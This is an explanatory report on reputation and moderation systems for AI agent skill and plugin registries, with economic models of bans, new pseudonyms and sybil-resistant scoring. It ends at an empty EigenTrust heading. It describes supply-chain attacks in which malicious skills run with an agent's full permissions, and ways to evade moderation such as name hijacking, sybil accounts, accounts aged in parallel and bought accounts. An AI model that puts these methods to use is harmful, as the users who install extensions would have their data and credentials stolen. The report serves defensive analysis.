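# Reputation systems for AI agent plugin registries, and whether they can keep out malicious packages that are listed again

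## How agent extensions are published, rated and removed

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks for a person by reading and writing files, running commands and calling online services. People give their agents new abilities by installing third-party extensions. Most of these come from open registries, which are public catalogues where anyone can publish with an account that costs almost nothing. A registry's reputation system rates accounts and packages using facts such as account age, downloads, reviews, scan results and past conduct, to help users decide what to install and operators decide what to hide. The hardest case for such a system is a publisher who lists a malicious package again under a new name after the registry removes it.

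### Skills, plugins and tool servers

A skill is a folder that must contain a file called SKILL.md, which has a short header giving the skill's name and description, followed by instructions for the agent in ordinary prose. The folder may also contain scripts, templates and reference documents. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the format's security, reports that several dozen agent products have adopted it.

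A tool server is a separate program that offers the agent a list of operations with defined inputs, such as searching a database for a name. It usually does this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface introduced in November 2024. Some tool servers run on the user's own machine with the user's permissions.

The word "plugin" has changed meaning. ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024, ran on the provider's servers and could perform only the operations listed in a manifest. They had to pass automated and human review before they reached the store. A plugin for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, is a package of code that OpenClaw loads into itself.

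An installed skill acts with the agent's permissions because nothing separates its instructions from the agent's other instructions. When a session starts, the agent software copies the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's request. If a request seems to match a description, the agent reads all of SKILL.md. If SKILL.md calls for a bundled script, the agent runs it and gives the model only the output, not the code.

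Li and colleagues describe the result with two sets, where D is the actions that a skill declares in its description and header, and A is everything the agent can do. A user who approves an installation looks at D but grants A. The approval covers every kind of action and carries over into every later session. It is also tied to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its contents, so anyone who later edits the files, whether the author or someone who has stolen the author's password, inherits the approval of everyone who installed the skill earlier.

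How tightly a skill is contained depends on the software that runs the agent. The same SKILL.md file runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API, but in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it runs with the local user's full privileges unless the user turns on isolation modes. An optional header field lets an author name the tools a skill may use. Claude Code applies this field, but Anthropic's toolkit for building agents does not read it. A registry listing therefore can't show how much damage a skill could do on a given machine.

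### One skill from upload to removal

To publish a skill on ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, a publisher signs in with a GitHub account and runs one command. A publisher here is an account, not necessarily one real person. ClawHub checks that the account may publish under the owner name it has chosen, validates the skill's name, version and files, and stores the release as pending while automated scanners examine that exact copy. Users cannot find a pending release through search or install it, and it never goes live if the scanners find it malicious or it keeps failing its checks. OpenClaw's *Publishing* describes this procedure as of 25 November 2026.

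The same rules guard against some easy ways of making a plugin look official. ClawHub rejects certain topic labels that publishers might give their own plugins, including "verified", "trusted" and "official". Only an account with access to the owner @example can publish a plugin called @example/calendar. A reserved prefix or handle like @example is called a namespace.

Skills.sh, a registry that Vercel runs, does not authenticate publishers or keep copies of their skills, and it downloads each skill from GitHub whenever somebody installs it, according to *Context Matters* (2026), an analysis of several skill registries. If a publisher renames their GitHub account, a stranger can therefore register the old name, recreate the repository and serve new contents to everyone who installs from the old listing. GitHub retires the names of repositories that have passed a certain download threshold,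 so this attack works only on less popular ones.

ClawHub ranks search results by how close the listing is in meaning to the query, with a boost for words that exactly match the skill's name. According to OpenClaw's *HTTP API* reference, downloads count only as a tie-breaker and a small, log-scaled addition, so going from ten downloads to a hundred adds as much as going from a thousand to ten thousand. Inflated downloads should therefore do little to raise a skill in search results. They probably help more in the plain listings, which anyone can sort by downloads or stars, and in the "trending" order, which ranks skills by installs over the previous seven days.

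Users install an extension with a single command. OpenClaw copies the folder into the user's workspace, records its source so that later updates come from the same place, and loads it at the next session. Users can check the latest scan result on the listing page before installing.

Any signed-in user can report a skill that misbehaves. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, the registry's documentation as of 7 May 2026, each report must include a reason, each user can have up to 20 active reports, and the registry automatically hides a skill once more than three different users have reported it. Reports against plugin packages only go into a queue for moderators. Moderators can restore a hidden skill, delete it or ban its publisher, and the owner can appeal.

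Deleting a listing stops further installations from it but does little else. Li and colleagues point out that copies persist in downstream repositories and on the machines of users who installed the skill, where the original approval still applies.

### Four kinds of trust signal

A trust signal is any visible fact that people or programs use to judge a publisher or a package. Today's registries have four kinds, based on identity, use, other people's judgement, and inspection.

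Identity signals, such as the age of a GitHub account or proof that a publisher controls a web domain, concern who published an extension. ClawHub has a procedure for when two parties claim the same name, and OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* lists the evidence its staff will consider: a GitHub organisation's history, official project pages that mention the name, proof of control over a domain or email domain, and control of the same name on other package registries. These signals help an established project defend its name but reveal little about a new account that claims no connection to anyone.

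Use signals count what people appear to have done with a package: downloads, installs and stars, though stars also express a little opinion. These events are often easy to produce. According to its May 2026 documentation, ClawHub computes installs from a small report that its command-line tool sends when a logged-in user synchronises their skills. Users can turn the report off, so the count misses some real users, and an author could raise it with a script that repeatedly installs their own skill.

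People can give their judgement through ratings, written reviews, reports and vouching. When accounts vouch for one another, they form an endorsement graph, a network that records who vouches for whom and how strongly, and a program can calculate scores from it. These judgements can give a user information that a download count can't, but on ClawHub people mostly don't supply them. *After the Party* (2026), a survey of the registry, reports that 77.86% of listings have neither a star nor a comment.

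Inspection means that a scanner or a human reviewer has examined an extension's contents. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* (version of 25 November 2026) describes an audit that combines NVIDIA's SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G and ClawHub's own ClawScan. The audit gives a status (pass, review, warn or malicious) and a separate risk level for how much power the skill would have if it worked as intended. An honest skill that posts to a social media account may well get "review" with medium risk. The audit mainly tests whether the name, description and requested access fit the actual contents, and OpenClaw warns users that a pass is no guarantee. Scanners also disagree a good deal. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) counted at least one SkillSpector finding on 91.4% of ClawHub skills and at least one A.I.G finding on 55.2%.

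When a publisher lists a removed package again from a new account, account age, downloads, reviews and any bad record all start from zero. But the package's contents stay the same unless the publisher alters them, so a scanner that recognised them once may recognise them again.

Some designers merge the signals into a reputation score, a single number or tier. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes one with four inputs, each between 0 and 1. Provenance (P) is an identity signal, running from 0 for an anonymous author who signs nothing to 1 for a verified organisation. Behaviour (B) comes from inspecting what the skill does. Community (C) lumps together use, age, issue reports and peer reviews. History (H) is 0 for a skill with past security incidents and 1 for a clean record. The default score is

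T = 0.3P + 0.3B + 0.2C + 0.2H

If an empty record counts as a clean one, these weights let an anonymous publisher relist a skill with a bad record without lowering its score. Suppose the skill has P = 0, its record has brought H down to 0, and its author publishes the same files again as a new skill. P and B stay the same. C falls to 0, which lowers the score by 0.2C, and H goes back up to 1, which raises it by 0.2. The net change is 0.2(1 − C), which is never negative, however popular the old skill was. Giving unknown skills a history of 0 would remove the gain, but it would also give every honest beginner the same history score as a known offender.

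### How ClawHub's rules have changed

ClawHub is the most useful example because its operators have rewritten the rules several times within a year under pressure from attacks. In early February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish, according to the security news site The Hacker News. The same report covered the discovery of the ClawHavoc campaign, which had added hundreds of malicious skills to the registry. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, responded with the reporting feature and its threshold of more than three reports.

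ClawHub began scanning skills the same month. According to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), ClawHub computed a SHA-256 hash of each skill, a fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes, and looked it up in the database of VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service. If there was no match, VirusTotal analysed the whole bundle. ClawHub approved skills with a benign verdict, put a warning on suspicious ones, blocked malicious ones and rescanned every skill daily in case a clean one turned bad. The hash lookup can catch only exact copies of known files, so the analysis had to catch altered copies. OpenClaw's maintainers called the arrangement "not a silver bullet", since a well-hidden prompt injection, text planted to hijack the agent, might get past it.

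A May 2026 copy of ClawHub's *Security + Moderation*, kept in a fork of the project's code, describes an automatic moderation hold on publishers. When the static scanner, which looks for known malicious patterns in files, flagged one upload as malicious, ClawHub hid all of that publisher's skills and hid new ones by default. An administrator could lift the hold after a false alarm. This is the ClawHub rule closest to reputation in the ordinary sense, since one bad act counts against everything published under the same name. It most affects publishers with large honest catalogues and has little effect on an attacker who uses each account once.

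The table gives the date of the report or page copy that shows each rule. The rule itself may be somewhat older.

| Date | Rule | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early February 2026 | GitHub account at least one week old; more than three reports hide a skill | The Hacker News |
| February 2026 | VirusTotal scan of every upload, repeated daily | The Hacker News |
| April 2026 | An error message asks for a GitHub account at least 14 days old | User-written guide on ClawHub |
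| 7 May 2026 | Documentation still gives one week | OpenClaw |
| May 2026 | One malicious scan result puts the whole publisher on hold | ClawHub |
| 24 May 2026 | Repeated uploads of prohibited content can bring a ban | OpenClaw |
| 25 June 2026 | Staff procedure for disputed names; no daily abuse check yet | OpenClaw |
| 25 November 2026 | Releases wait for scans; daily abuse check, automatic warnings and possible bans | OpenClaw, OpenClaw |

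The waiting period is the least certain entry. The guide quotes the 14-day message as one that publishers encountered, so the operators may have lengthened the wait without updating the documentation, or lengthened it and later reversed the change. OpenClaw's *Publishing* page of November gives no minimum age, so it is unclear whether the rule still applies.

The newest layer, added some time between 25 June and 25 November 2026, is a daily check of what OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* calls "publisher abuse pressure" signals. If a publisher's signals reach the threshold for a potential ban, ClawHub can send an automatic warning with a deadline. If the publisher is still over the threshold at the next eligible scan after the deadline, ClawHub may act against the account automatically. Automatic enforcement excludes signals in which the operators have less confidence. A banned account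 loses its access tokens, and its owner can request a review through an appeal form.

OpenClaw does not list the signals there, but *Acceptable Usage*, its current rules for publishers, describes the conduct it objects to. The rules forbid flooding the registry with near-identical skills and inflating installs or stars through fake accounts, paid engagement or scripts that repeatedly install a publisher's own skill. They also address returning packages directly by barring publishers from creating or rotating accounts to evade bans, and from repeatedly uploading content that moderators have hidden, removed or blocked "without fixing the underlying issue". Honest publishers can therefore correct the fault, raise the version number and upload again. OpenClaw adds that a signal "does not prove abuse by itself", and it does not promise a warning first in obvious cases.

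These prohibitions depend on operators being able to tell that two accounts belong to the same person. *Context Matters* found in early 2026 that ClawHub's API exposed the email address behind each publisher's GitHub account. This was a privacy fault, but it also shows that the registry held information that could help link accounts. However, email addresses are about as easy to get as GitHub accounts. The daily check also assesses each publisher separately, so an attacker who spreads ten skills over ten accounts would presumably generate much less pressure on any one of them than a spammer with ten on a single account.

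### Fixed tiers and slow badges

Skilldex, a package manager and registry for skills, makes almost no use of accumulated reputation. *Skilldex* (Saha and Hemanth, 2026) describes two tiers. The maintainers assign "verified" by hand to skills that Anthropic itself has published. All other skills are "community", a tier open to anyone with a GitHub account, and a skill cannot move up through good conduct. Saha and Hemanth rejected star ratings, karma points and intermediate tiers because, they argue, all of these inflate over time until they no longer carry information. They support this with a 2008 study by Dellarocas and Wood of reporting bias in online feedback, but do not measure inflation on a skill registry.

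The argument holds for the top tier, which nobody can enter by deception because it accepts no new entrants. The drawback is in the community tier, where a careful author with fifty well-made skills has the same label as a new account, and a publisher whom the maintainers removed would return with the same standing as before.

Skilldex gives each skill a score from 0 to 100, but the score measures only whether the files follow Anthropic's format, with a readable header, a description of at least 30 words and no broken links, so a malicious skill can still score well. Neither the score nor the tier blocks installation. Saha and Hemanth call this principle "warnings over blockers" and argue that strict gatekeeping drives users to workarounds.

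The Visual Studio Marketplace, Microsoft's registry of add-ons for its code editors, lists mostly ordinary software extensions but faces the same problem of malicious packages being listed again. According to Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (11 June 2025), a publisher earns the blue "verified" mark by proving control of a web domain and keeping both the domain and the extensions in good standing for at least six months. This is a form of newcomer penalty, meaning worse treatment for new accounts until they have built a record. It gives a ban some weight, since a banned publisher who wants the mark back has to wait another six months.

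Publishers can list extensions without the mark, however, so the six-month wait deters only attackers who want the mark. Microsoft otherwise relies on inspection and removal. It scans each package on arrival and again shortly afterwards, runs it in a sandbox to watch its behaviour, and automatically rejects publisher names that users could easily confuse with popular ones. In the first months of 2025 it reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code and removed 110.

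When Microsoft takes down a malicious extension for VS Code, its most widely used editor, the editor also uninstalls existing copies and blocks new installations. OpenClaw's moderation page describes no comparable measure, but advises users not to install held or hidden releases. In the same post, Microsoft listed better reputation indicators and reviews as future work, so in mid-2025 its reputation system was still mostly a badge, some counters and a team of reviewers.

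### How publishers cheat the signals

Sybil accounts are multiple accounts that one party controls but presents as belonging to different people. Under ClawHub's May 2026 rule, for example, one person could use four accounts to report a competitor's legitimate skill and have it hidden until a moderator intervened.

Reputation laundering means applying trust earned by one account, package or kind of work to something that did not earn it. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral*, an interview with the OpenClaw project's maintainers, Vincent Koc describes an example in which people copied other contributors' pull requests (proposed code changes) to raise their own count of accepted changes, because the project displayed that count as a badge and the maintainers saw it as a sign of trust.

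Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one. For example, a publisher banned from ClawHub might open another GitHub account, wait a week and upload as a newcomer. Re-listing means publishing a removed malicious package again, under a new name, from a new account or on another registry. If the calendar skill had been malware and ClawHub had deleted it on Monday, publishing it on Skills.sh on Tuesday would be a re-listing.

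Whitewashing and re-listing often happen together, but they need different defences. A banned publisher can return with an entirely new package, which comparison with the old files would not catch. Someone else can also upload the removed malware from an account with a clean record, which banning the original publisher does not prevent.

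## Theory: what a ban costs a publisher who can open a new account

A banned publisher who can open a new account loses only the difference in value between the old account and the new one. Economists studied this problem for online auctions and discussion forums long before agent registries existed. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) found that a community can sustain a good deal of cooperation even when anyone can freely replace a bad name with a new one, provided that it treats newcomers badly.

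### Newcomers who pay their dues

In Friedman and Resnick's model, a large population plays a repeated game. In each round the players pair off at random, and each one either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1, and two cheaters get nothing. After each round a fraction α of the players leaves and as many new ones arrive, so a player stays for 1/α rounds on average. Players can see the full record of the name they are paired with, but not who is using it.

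When names are permanent, players can easily maintain cooperation by cooperating with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous round. A player who cheats gains 1 now but loses 2 in the next round, so anyone who is likely to still be playing then does better by cooperating.

When names are free, the rule stops working. A cheat collects the payoff of 2, drops the name and meets the next partner as a newcomer, with whom everyone cooperates. In theory, players could deter this by all cheating forever once anyone has cheated. Friedman and Resnick show how fragile this is by assuming that, with a small probability ε, a player does the opposite of what they intended, for example because they hit the wrong key. One such mistake then ends cooperation for good. Punishing everyone for only a few rounds fails too, because in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every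 round. A few malicious players who enjoy causing trouble have much the same effect as mistakes.

The convention that still works is "paying your dues", in which veterans cooperate with each other and newcomers cooperate with each other. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran cheats some fraction of the time. Friedman and Resnick choose the lowest fraction that makes switching to a new name unattractive. For a large population and rare mistakes, that fraction is 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)].

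With α = 0.1, players stay for ten rounds on average and the fraction is about 0.585. A veteran who cheats another veteran gains 1, but has a 0.9 chance of still playing in the next round, now as a newcomer. Their partner in that round is a veteran nine times in ten, and they lose 2 if that veteran cheats them. Otherwise the partner is another newcomer, and they miss the 1 that a veteran could have taken. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.585 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 1.0, which cancels the gain.

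These dues lower the community's total payoff. A veteran who cheats a newcomer gets 2 and the newcomer loses 1, for a total of 1, while two cooperators would have had 2 between them. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), which is about 0.95 when the turnover rate α is 0.1 and 0.86 when it is 0.25. The loss grows with turnover, which is a drawback for a young registry where many publishers are new.

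### Why no other rule does much better

Friedman and Resnick then prove that this loss is close to the minimum. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no player can do better by changing only their own behaviour. When α is below 0.3, mistakes are rare, and the population is large enough that some mistakes still happen in every round, no equilibrium yields an average payoff noticeably above 1 − α/(2 − α).

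In the proof, veterans must do better than newcomers on average, by enough to stop people from cheating and coming back as newcomers. The least wasteful way to create that gap is for veterans to take something from newcomers, because the veteran then keeps part of what the newcomer loses. A gentler rule that spared newcomers this loss after any round in which nobody cheated would rarely apply. With 10,000 players and one accidental cheat per thousand moves, a round without cheating comes up about once in 22,000 rounds.

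The second idea matters for registries because it implies that dues are more wasteful when nobody receives them. Friedman and Resnick call time-consuming registration "clearly wasteful" for this reason. ClawHub's one-week rule is a penalty of that kind, because the new publisher loses a week that no other publisher gains.

Buyers can have reason to distrust newcomers even when nobody sets out to punish them. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, describes sellers who live for two periods and change their name if the first sale goes wrong. Sellers who have failed are then overrepresented among those with blank records. Suppose half of all sellers are good, good sellers succeed 90% of the time and bad ones succeed 50% of the time. A buyer should then put the chance that a seller with a blank record is good at about 42% instead of 50%. *Manipulation-resistant reputation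 for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) still treats distrust of newcomers as an unavoidable social harm wherever people can easily replace their names.

### Fees and once-only identifiers

Friedman and Resnick consider two ways to avoid treating newcomers badly. One is to charge for each name. If the operator divides each round's fees among the previous round's players, the fee is a transfer and wastes nothing. But the payouts would encourage people to stay after they have lost interest, and someone who expects to leave soon would not get their money back. If the operator keeps the fees or gives them to charity, those problems go away, but the fee shuts out people who have little to gain from joining.

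In their example, α = 0.1, which makes a lifetime of full cooperation worth 10. Poor players feel a fee at its face value, and wealthy players feel it at one hundredth of that. To keep the wealthy honest, the fee F must satisfy 0.9 × 0.01 × F ≥ 1, so it must be at least 111, which no poor player would pay for something worth 10. A fee of 5 would let the poor in but leave the wealthy free to cheat and register again as often as they liked. On a registry, the wealthy player might be a criminal group with stolen money, and the poor one a student who gives away a calendar skill. Since most people who publish free extensions earn nothing directly from them, even a small fee could deter many of them.

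A bond is easier on honest people because publishers get it back unless they misbehave. Friedman and Resnick worried that bonds need a central authority to decide who has misbehaved, and they thought people on the internet would distrust one. A registry already has moderators who make such decisions.

Their preferred remedy is a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A trusted intermediary gives each person at most one per "arena", meaning a site or group of sites, and promises not to reveal who holds it. People can still use ordinary names, but nobody trusts those, so using a once-in-a-lifetime identifier is a commitment not to return under another name. This produces as much cooperation as real names would, without a fee that excludes poor people.

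The intermediary does not need to know which identifier a person holds. Friedman and Resnick explain the method, called a blind signature, with an envelope and carbon paper. The applicant puts a letter naming their new identifier into an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before, then signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. The applicant can then take out the letter and show it to anyone. The intermediary could still guess who holds an identifier if it appears right after a request, so applicants should wait a random time before using theirs.

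The scheme's drawback for honest newcomers is that they have to prove who they are to somebody. Anyone who can't or won't is left with an ordinary name, which others distrust. A mistaken ban also does much more harm, because the person has no second identifier. If ClawHub and Skills.sh were separate arenas, a publisher banned from one could start clean on the other. A single arena for all registries would prevent this, but it would also let observers link everything a person publishes.

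### When the threat of a ban is enough

Cabral gives the simplest version of the deterrence condition. A seller who can save an amount e by skimping on quality stays honest if the cost A of establishing a new name is greater than e/δ, where δ is the discount factor, the value today of a unit of money one period from now. The saving is divided by δ because the cheat pays for the new name only in the next period. A could consist of advertising or a period of selling at low prices, and its form does not matter much.

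For a publisher, A is mostly the advantage that an established account has over a new one, added up over the time it takes to become established again. Suppose that this advantage is worth 10 a month, that a new account needs six months of dues to catch up, and that δ is 0.9 a month. The reset cost is

10 + 9 + 8.1 + 7.3 + 6.6 + 5.9 ≈ 47

If a ban is certain, an attack worth 30 leaves the publisher worse off, but an attack worth 60 leaves the publisher 13 ahead even after serving the dues in full. The loss from a ban is a(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ), where a is the advantage per month and T is the number of months of dues. The table shows how the loss of 47 changes when one assumption changes.

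| Change | Expected cost of the ban |
|---|---|
| None | 47 |
| Dues last twelve months | 72 |
| Dues never end | 100 |
| Discount factor is 0.5 | 20 |
| The registry catches only half of all attacks | 23 |

Lengthening probation therefore helps less and less. With these numbers, no length of probation deters an attack worth more than 100, but honest new publishers must serve every extra month.

The table also assumes that the gain from an attack is fixed, which favors reputation systems. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model AI agents that sell services under names they can replace, and let the gain grow with reputation, since a trusted seller handles more of other people's money. A seller earns a fee f on each unit of business and could instead steal a share θ of it. In the limiting case where reputation changes very slowly and there is no deposit to lose,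 a better reputation makes theft more tempting whenever θ(1 − δ) is greater than f, where δ is the discount factor. With the values they use for their simulations, θ = 0.7 and f = 0.06, this happens when δ is below about 0.91. Theft may still be unprofitable in that range, but the margin of safety shrinks as the account gets more popular. The same is plausible for extensions, because an attacker who controls a skill with 50,000 users can rob more people than one who controls a skill with 50.

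Gatta and colleagues also compare a seller who has to restart under a new name with one who keeps the old name and a worse score. If future business is worth the same to both, the seller who keeps the name has more reason to cheat, because part of the record survives. This suggests that a registry deters publishers less by deleting a malicious skill and leaving the publisher's account and other listings in place than by banning the publisher.

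### Accounts can age in parallel

A waiting period for new accounts delays only a banned publisher's first return, because accounts can wait at the same time. With a seven-day wait, someone who registers a hundred accounts on Monday can use all of them the following Monday. If they instead register ten a day, then after the first week ten more accounts become usable every day, with about seventy still waiting. Raising the wait to 14 days increases the number waiting to about 140, but ten accounts still become usable each day.

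A rate limit caps how many accounts or uploads one person gets in a week, but a registry can't enforce one while people can open free accounts without revealing who they are. This problem cannot arise in Friedman and Resnick's model, because each player uses one name at a time and plays one match per round. A player therefore can't go through the newcomer period under a hundred names at once.

The calculation that gave 47 also fails when an attacker ages accounts in parallel. If the dues consist only of waiting, an attacker with a few spare accounts that have already served their six months can switch to the next one on the day of the ban and lose almost nothing. Dues paid in money are harder to avoid this way, since a hundred deposits cost a hundred times as much as one. Work that somebody has to do separately for each account is also harder to avoid, although automation makes much of it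 easy.

The wait still delays an attacker who did not prepare, and it gives the operators a week to notice a batch of accounts opened together. But it does little against a prepared attacker, and it delays an honest developer with one account and one skill by the full week.

### Thieves who have no use for a good name

All of these models describe sellers who want to stay in business. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) names four things that decide how well reputation works: how unsure buyers are about the seller, how fast they learn, how much the seller values future dealings, and how strongly demand responds to reputation. Someone who uploads a skill to steal passwords and cryptocurrency keys over a weekend may put almost no value on future dealings under that name. Demand may also respond little to reputation on a registry like ClawHub, where downloads barely affect search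 ranking and most listings have no stars or comments.

An established account gives this publisher almost no advantage, so the reset cost in the table is also close to zero. After a ban, the publisher only has to pay for another account and for disguising the package. If that costs 2 and an attack brings in 30 before removal, the publisher makes 28 each time and has no reason to stop. A longer period of dues cannot fix this. Cabral gives the example of a borrower who gets only small loans at first. If the borrower is so impatient that they would run off with the money even if no other lender would ever deal with them again, no period of small loans makes them honest.

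In Friedman and Resnick's model, malicious players are a small, fixed part of the population whom nothing deters, and the dues are meant to keep everyone else honest in spite of them. On this reading, the theorem is of little help in judging whether a registry can discourage malware authors. It is more relevant to ordinary publishers who might be tempted to cut corners, for example by inflating their install counts or slipping advertising into an update.

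Against an attacker who steals quickly and abandons the account, a registry can still make each account harder or more expensive to open, through identity checks or fees, or reduce what the attacker gains from each attack. Removing malicious packages faster, or uninstalling them from users' machines as Microsoft does for VS Code, reduces the gain without a reputation system. Restricting what a new account can reach also reduces it. This kind of newcomer penalty can work even on attackers who don't care about their reputation, because it limits the damage of their first attack and doesn't rely on the threat of restrictions on a second.

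Some thieves do want a good reputation, because it brings more victims. They would build up an honest record and then exploit it to steal, which is the behaviour that Gatta and colleagues model. A ban does hurt them, because they lose that record when they open a new account.

### Buying a good name

The figure of 47 also depends on the assumption that a banned publisher has to build up a new account from nothing, but they might buy one instead. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis 1999) models firms whose only asset is a name that sums up their record, which owners can sell without customers seeing that it has changed hands. It shows that a market for names then always exists, and that there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. Incapable owners have a strong reason to buy a good name because, unlike capable owners, they can't earn one by doing good work. A later version of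 the model, *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis 2001), finds that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

Friedman and Resnick treat reputation as a motive for behaving well, while Tadelis treats it mainly as information about who somebody is. Account sales undermine both uses. They also limit the cost of a ban to the price of an equally good account. A publisher who would lose 47 by starting over, but can buy such an account for 15, loses only 15. Prices could easily be that low, because a developer who has lost interest in a project has no other way to make money from the account. A bought account also passes any age check immediately.

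It doesn't follow that registries should forbid every transfer. Tadelis (2002), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, finds that owners close to retirement keep working hard if they can sell the name when they leave. He warns that if changes of ownership become public, the market can collapse, removing that incentive. Other economists disagree on both points. Filipovich (2000) examined several model economies in which trade in names did not improve the quality of what people sold and sometimes made it worse. Hakenes and Peitz (2004) built a model in which names keep their price even though customers can see that the owner has changed, because customers believe, correctly in equilibrium, that the new owner is good as well.

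It would be dangerous for a registry to rely on Hakenes and Peitz's result, because the result depends on honest buyers outbidding dishonest ones. A buyer who can rob every existing user of a skill through one update may be willing to pay more than any honest developer. A notice that a skill has a new owner would still be useful, but only if users or scanners treated the next update with suspicion.

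### Verified pseudonyms

Makridis (2026) returns to the once-only identifier in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*. He proposes that people prove privately that they are unique human beings, then appear in public under a lasting pseudonym. In his model, which extends Friedman and Resnick's, a user misbehaves if the gain exceeds the chance of getting caught times the discounted loss. The loss is the cost of getting a new identity plus the gap in value between good standing and a newcomer's standing. A verified pseudonym raises the cost of a new identity. To widen the gap in standing, Makridis would give accounts privileges that their holders cannot sell or transfer. This also addresses Tadelis's market in names, although people could still sell the whole login. He prefers verified pseudonyms to real-name rules, partly because South Korea's compulsory identity checks for online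 comments, which its Constitutional Court struck down in 2012, reduced participation more clearly than they improved behaviour.

*Personhood credentials* (2024) requires each issuer to aim to give a person only one credential. When the person shows it to a service, the service learns only that they hold a valid credential or, if they agree, that they have not yet used it with that service. A registry needs the second fact, because it would let the registry refuse a banned publisher a second account without learning anyone's name.

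The limit is one credential per person from each issuer, however, so a registry that accepted credentials from ten issuers would let one person hold ten accounts. Friedman and Resnick argued that competing intermediaries would have to share information about whom they had already served, and suggested auctioning a monopoly instead. A person can also borrow or rent someone else's credential. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to refuse, at least where the credential depends on their true identity, but a criminal needs to find only a few who agree. A ban would then cost roughly as much as hiring another person, which is much more than a free GitHub account but possibly still less than one successful theft brings in.

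Issuers also have to establish that an applicant is a single person. A separate paper with almost the same title, *Personhood Credentials* (2025), describes several approaches from blockchain projects. Idena gives its participants a kind of Turing test, Humanode scans their faces, and BrightID and Proof of Humanity rely on social connections and on existing members who vouch for new ones. Vouching needs no documents or special hardware, but it works only as well as the system can stop fake people from vouching for one another.

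## Theory: which scoring rules resist fake endorsers

One person can create many accounts that vouch for one another, so vouching alone cannot separate a hundred developers from one person with a hundred accounts. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) is about a network in which one machine has to decide whether several remote accounts belong to different parties. The machine can trust an agency that certifies accounts, test the accounts itself, or rely on accounts it has already accepted to vouch for them. Douceur argued that without the agency, testing and vouching work only under conditions that no large open system meets.

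A system can test whether accounts belong to different people by requiring each one to do some work, such as solving a computing puzzle within a time limit. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so someone with fifty times that participant's computing power can pass as fifty people. The accounts also have to be tested at the same time, or an attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and create any number of accounts. A puzzle at sign-up would therefore do little to protect a registry, because people sign up on different days.

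Vouching fails in a similar way. Suppose the machine accepts any account that three accepted accounts vouch for. An attacker who gets three accounts accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. If the machine requires twenty vouches, the attacker must get twenty accounts accepted first, but can then add others without limit.

A registry has a central operator, so Douceur's argument does not rule out certifying publishers. ClawHub and Skilldex instead rely on GitHub accounts to identify publishers, but GitHub does not establish that each account belongs to a different person. Douceur warned about relying on another system for identity, citing a storage system that identified machines partly by their internet addresses. A proposed privacy feature for those addresses would have removed much of the protection against fake identities without any change to the storage system.

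### What it means for a score to be sybil-proof

A registry that cannot tell how many people are behind its accounts can still look for a scoring rule under which creating extra accounts brings no advantage. Endorsements form a graph, with an arrow from each endorser to the account it endorses. A reputation function uses the whole graph to give every account a score. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of arrows, so that swapping the accounts' names would not affect the scoring. Counting endorsements is symmetric, but measuring how much trust reaches an account from the registry's own staff is not, because the calculation treats staff accounts differently from others.

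*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) asks which scoring functions withstand an attacker who can create many accounts. The attacker can invent any vouches among these accounts and divide the vouches received from honest people between them, but cannot add to the honest vouches. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) uses two standards to teach the result. A function is value-sybilproof if none of the attacker's accounts can score higher than the attacker would have with one account. It is rank-sybilproof if none of them can overtake an account that would otherwise have ranked above the attacker.

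No symmetric function is rank-sybilproof, except a trivial one that gives everybody the same score. Suppose a developer, Ana, has the best score on a registry and an attacker has a poor one. The attacker opens one fake account for every account in the graph and copies every vouch at the same strength. The graph now has two identical halves, one real and one fake. A symmetric function's scores depend only on the pattern of vouches, so the fake Ana gets the same score as the real one, and the attacker owns an account that ties for first place. With 10,000 publishers this takes 10,000 fake accounts, but the attacker may not need to copy everything. Under a stronger version of the theorem, every nontrivial symmetric function has graphs in which one fake account is enough.

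The copy fails if the calculation starts from real accounts that the registry has chosen, because the fake half can then receive only the trust that honest people have placed in the attacker.

### Counting and averaging

Three common rules give very different scores for the same small graph. A trusted user, T, vouches for a developer, B, with strength 5. B vouches for X with strength 2, perhaps because X once sent in useful fixes. X is an attacker who opens 100 accounts that endorse X and X's calendar skill.

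If a rule counts endorsements, 100 fake accounts can add 100 to a skill's total. Averages are no harder to inflate. If ten real users have given the skill one star each, 70 fake five-star ratings raise its average to 4.5, and 100 raise it to about 4.6. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Rating*, by Tran, Min and colleagues, describes how students used scripts to vote repeatedly for their own universities in a poll on the website Slashdot. Giving more weight to older accounts helps only until the fake accounts have aged.

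### EigenTrust

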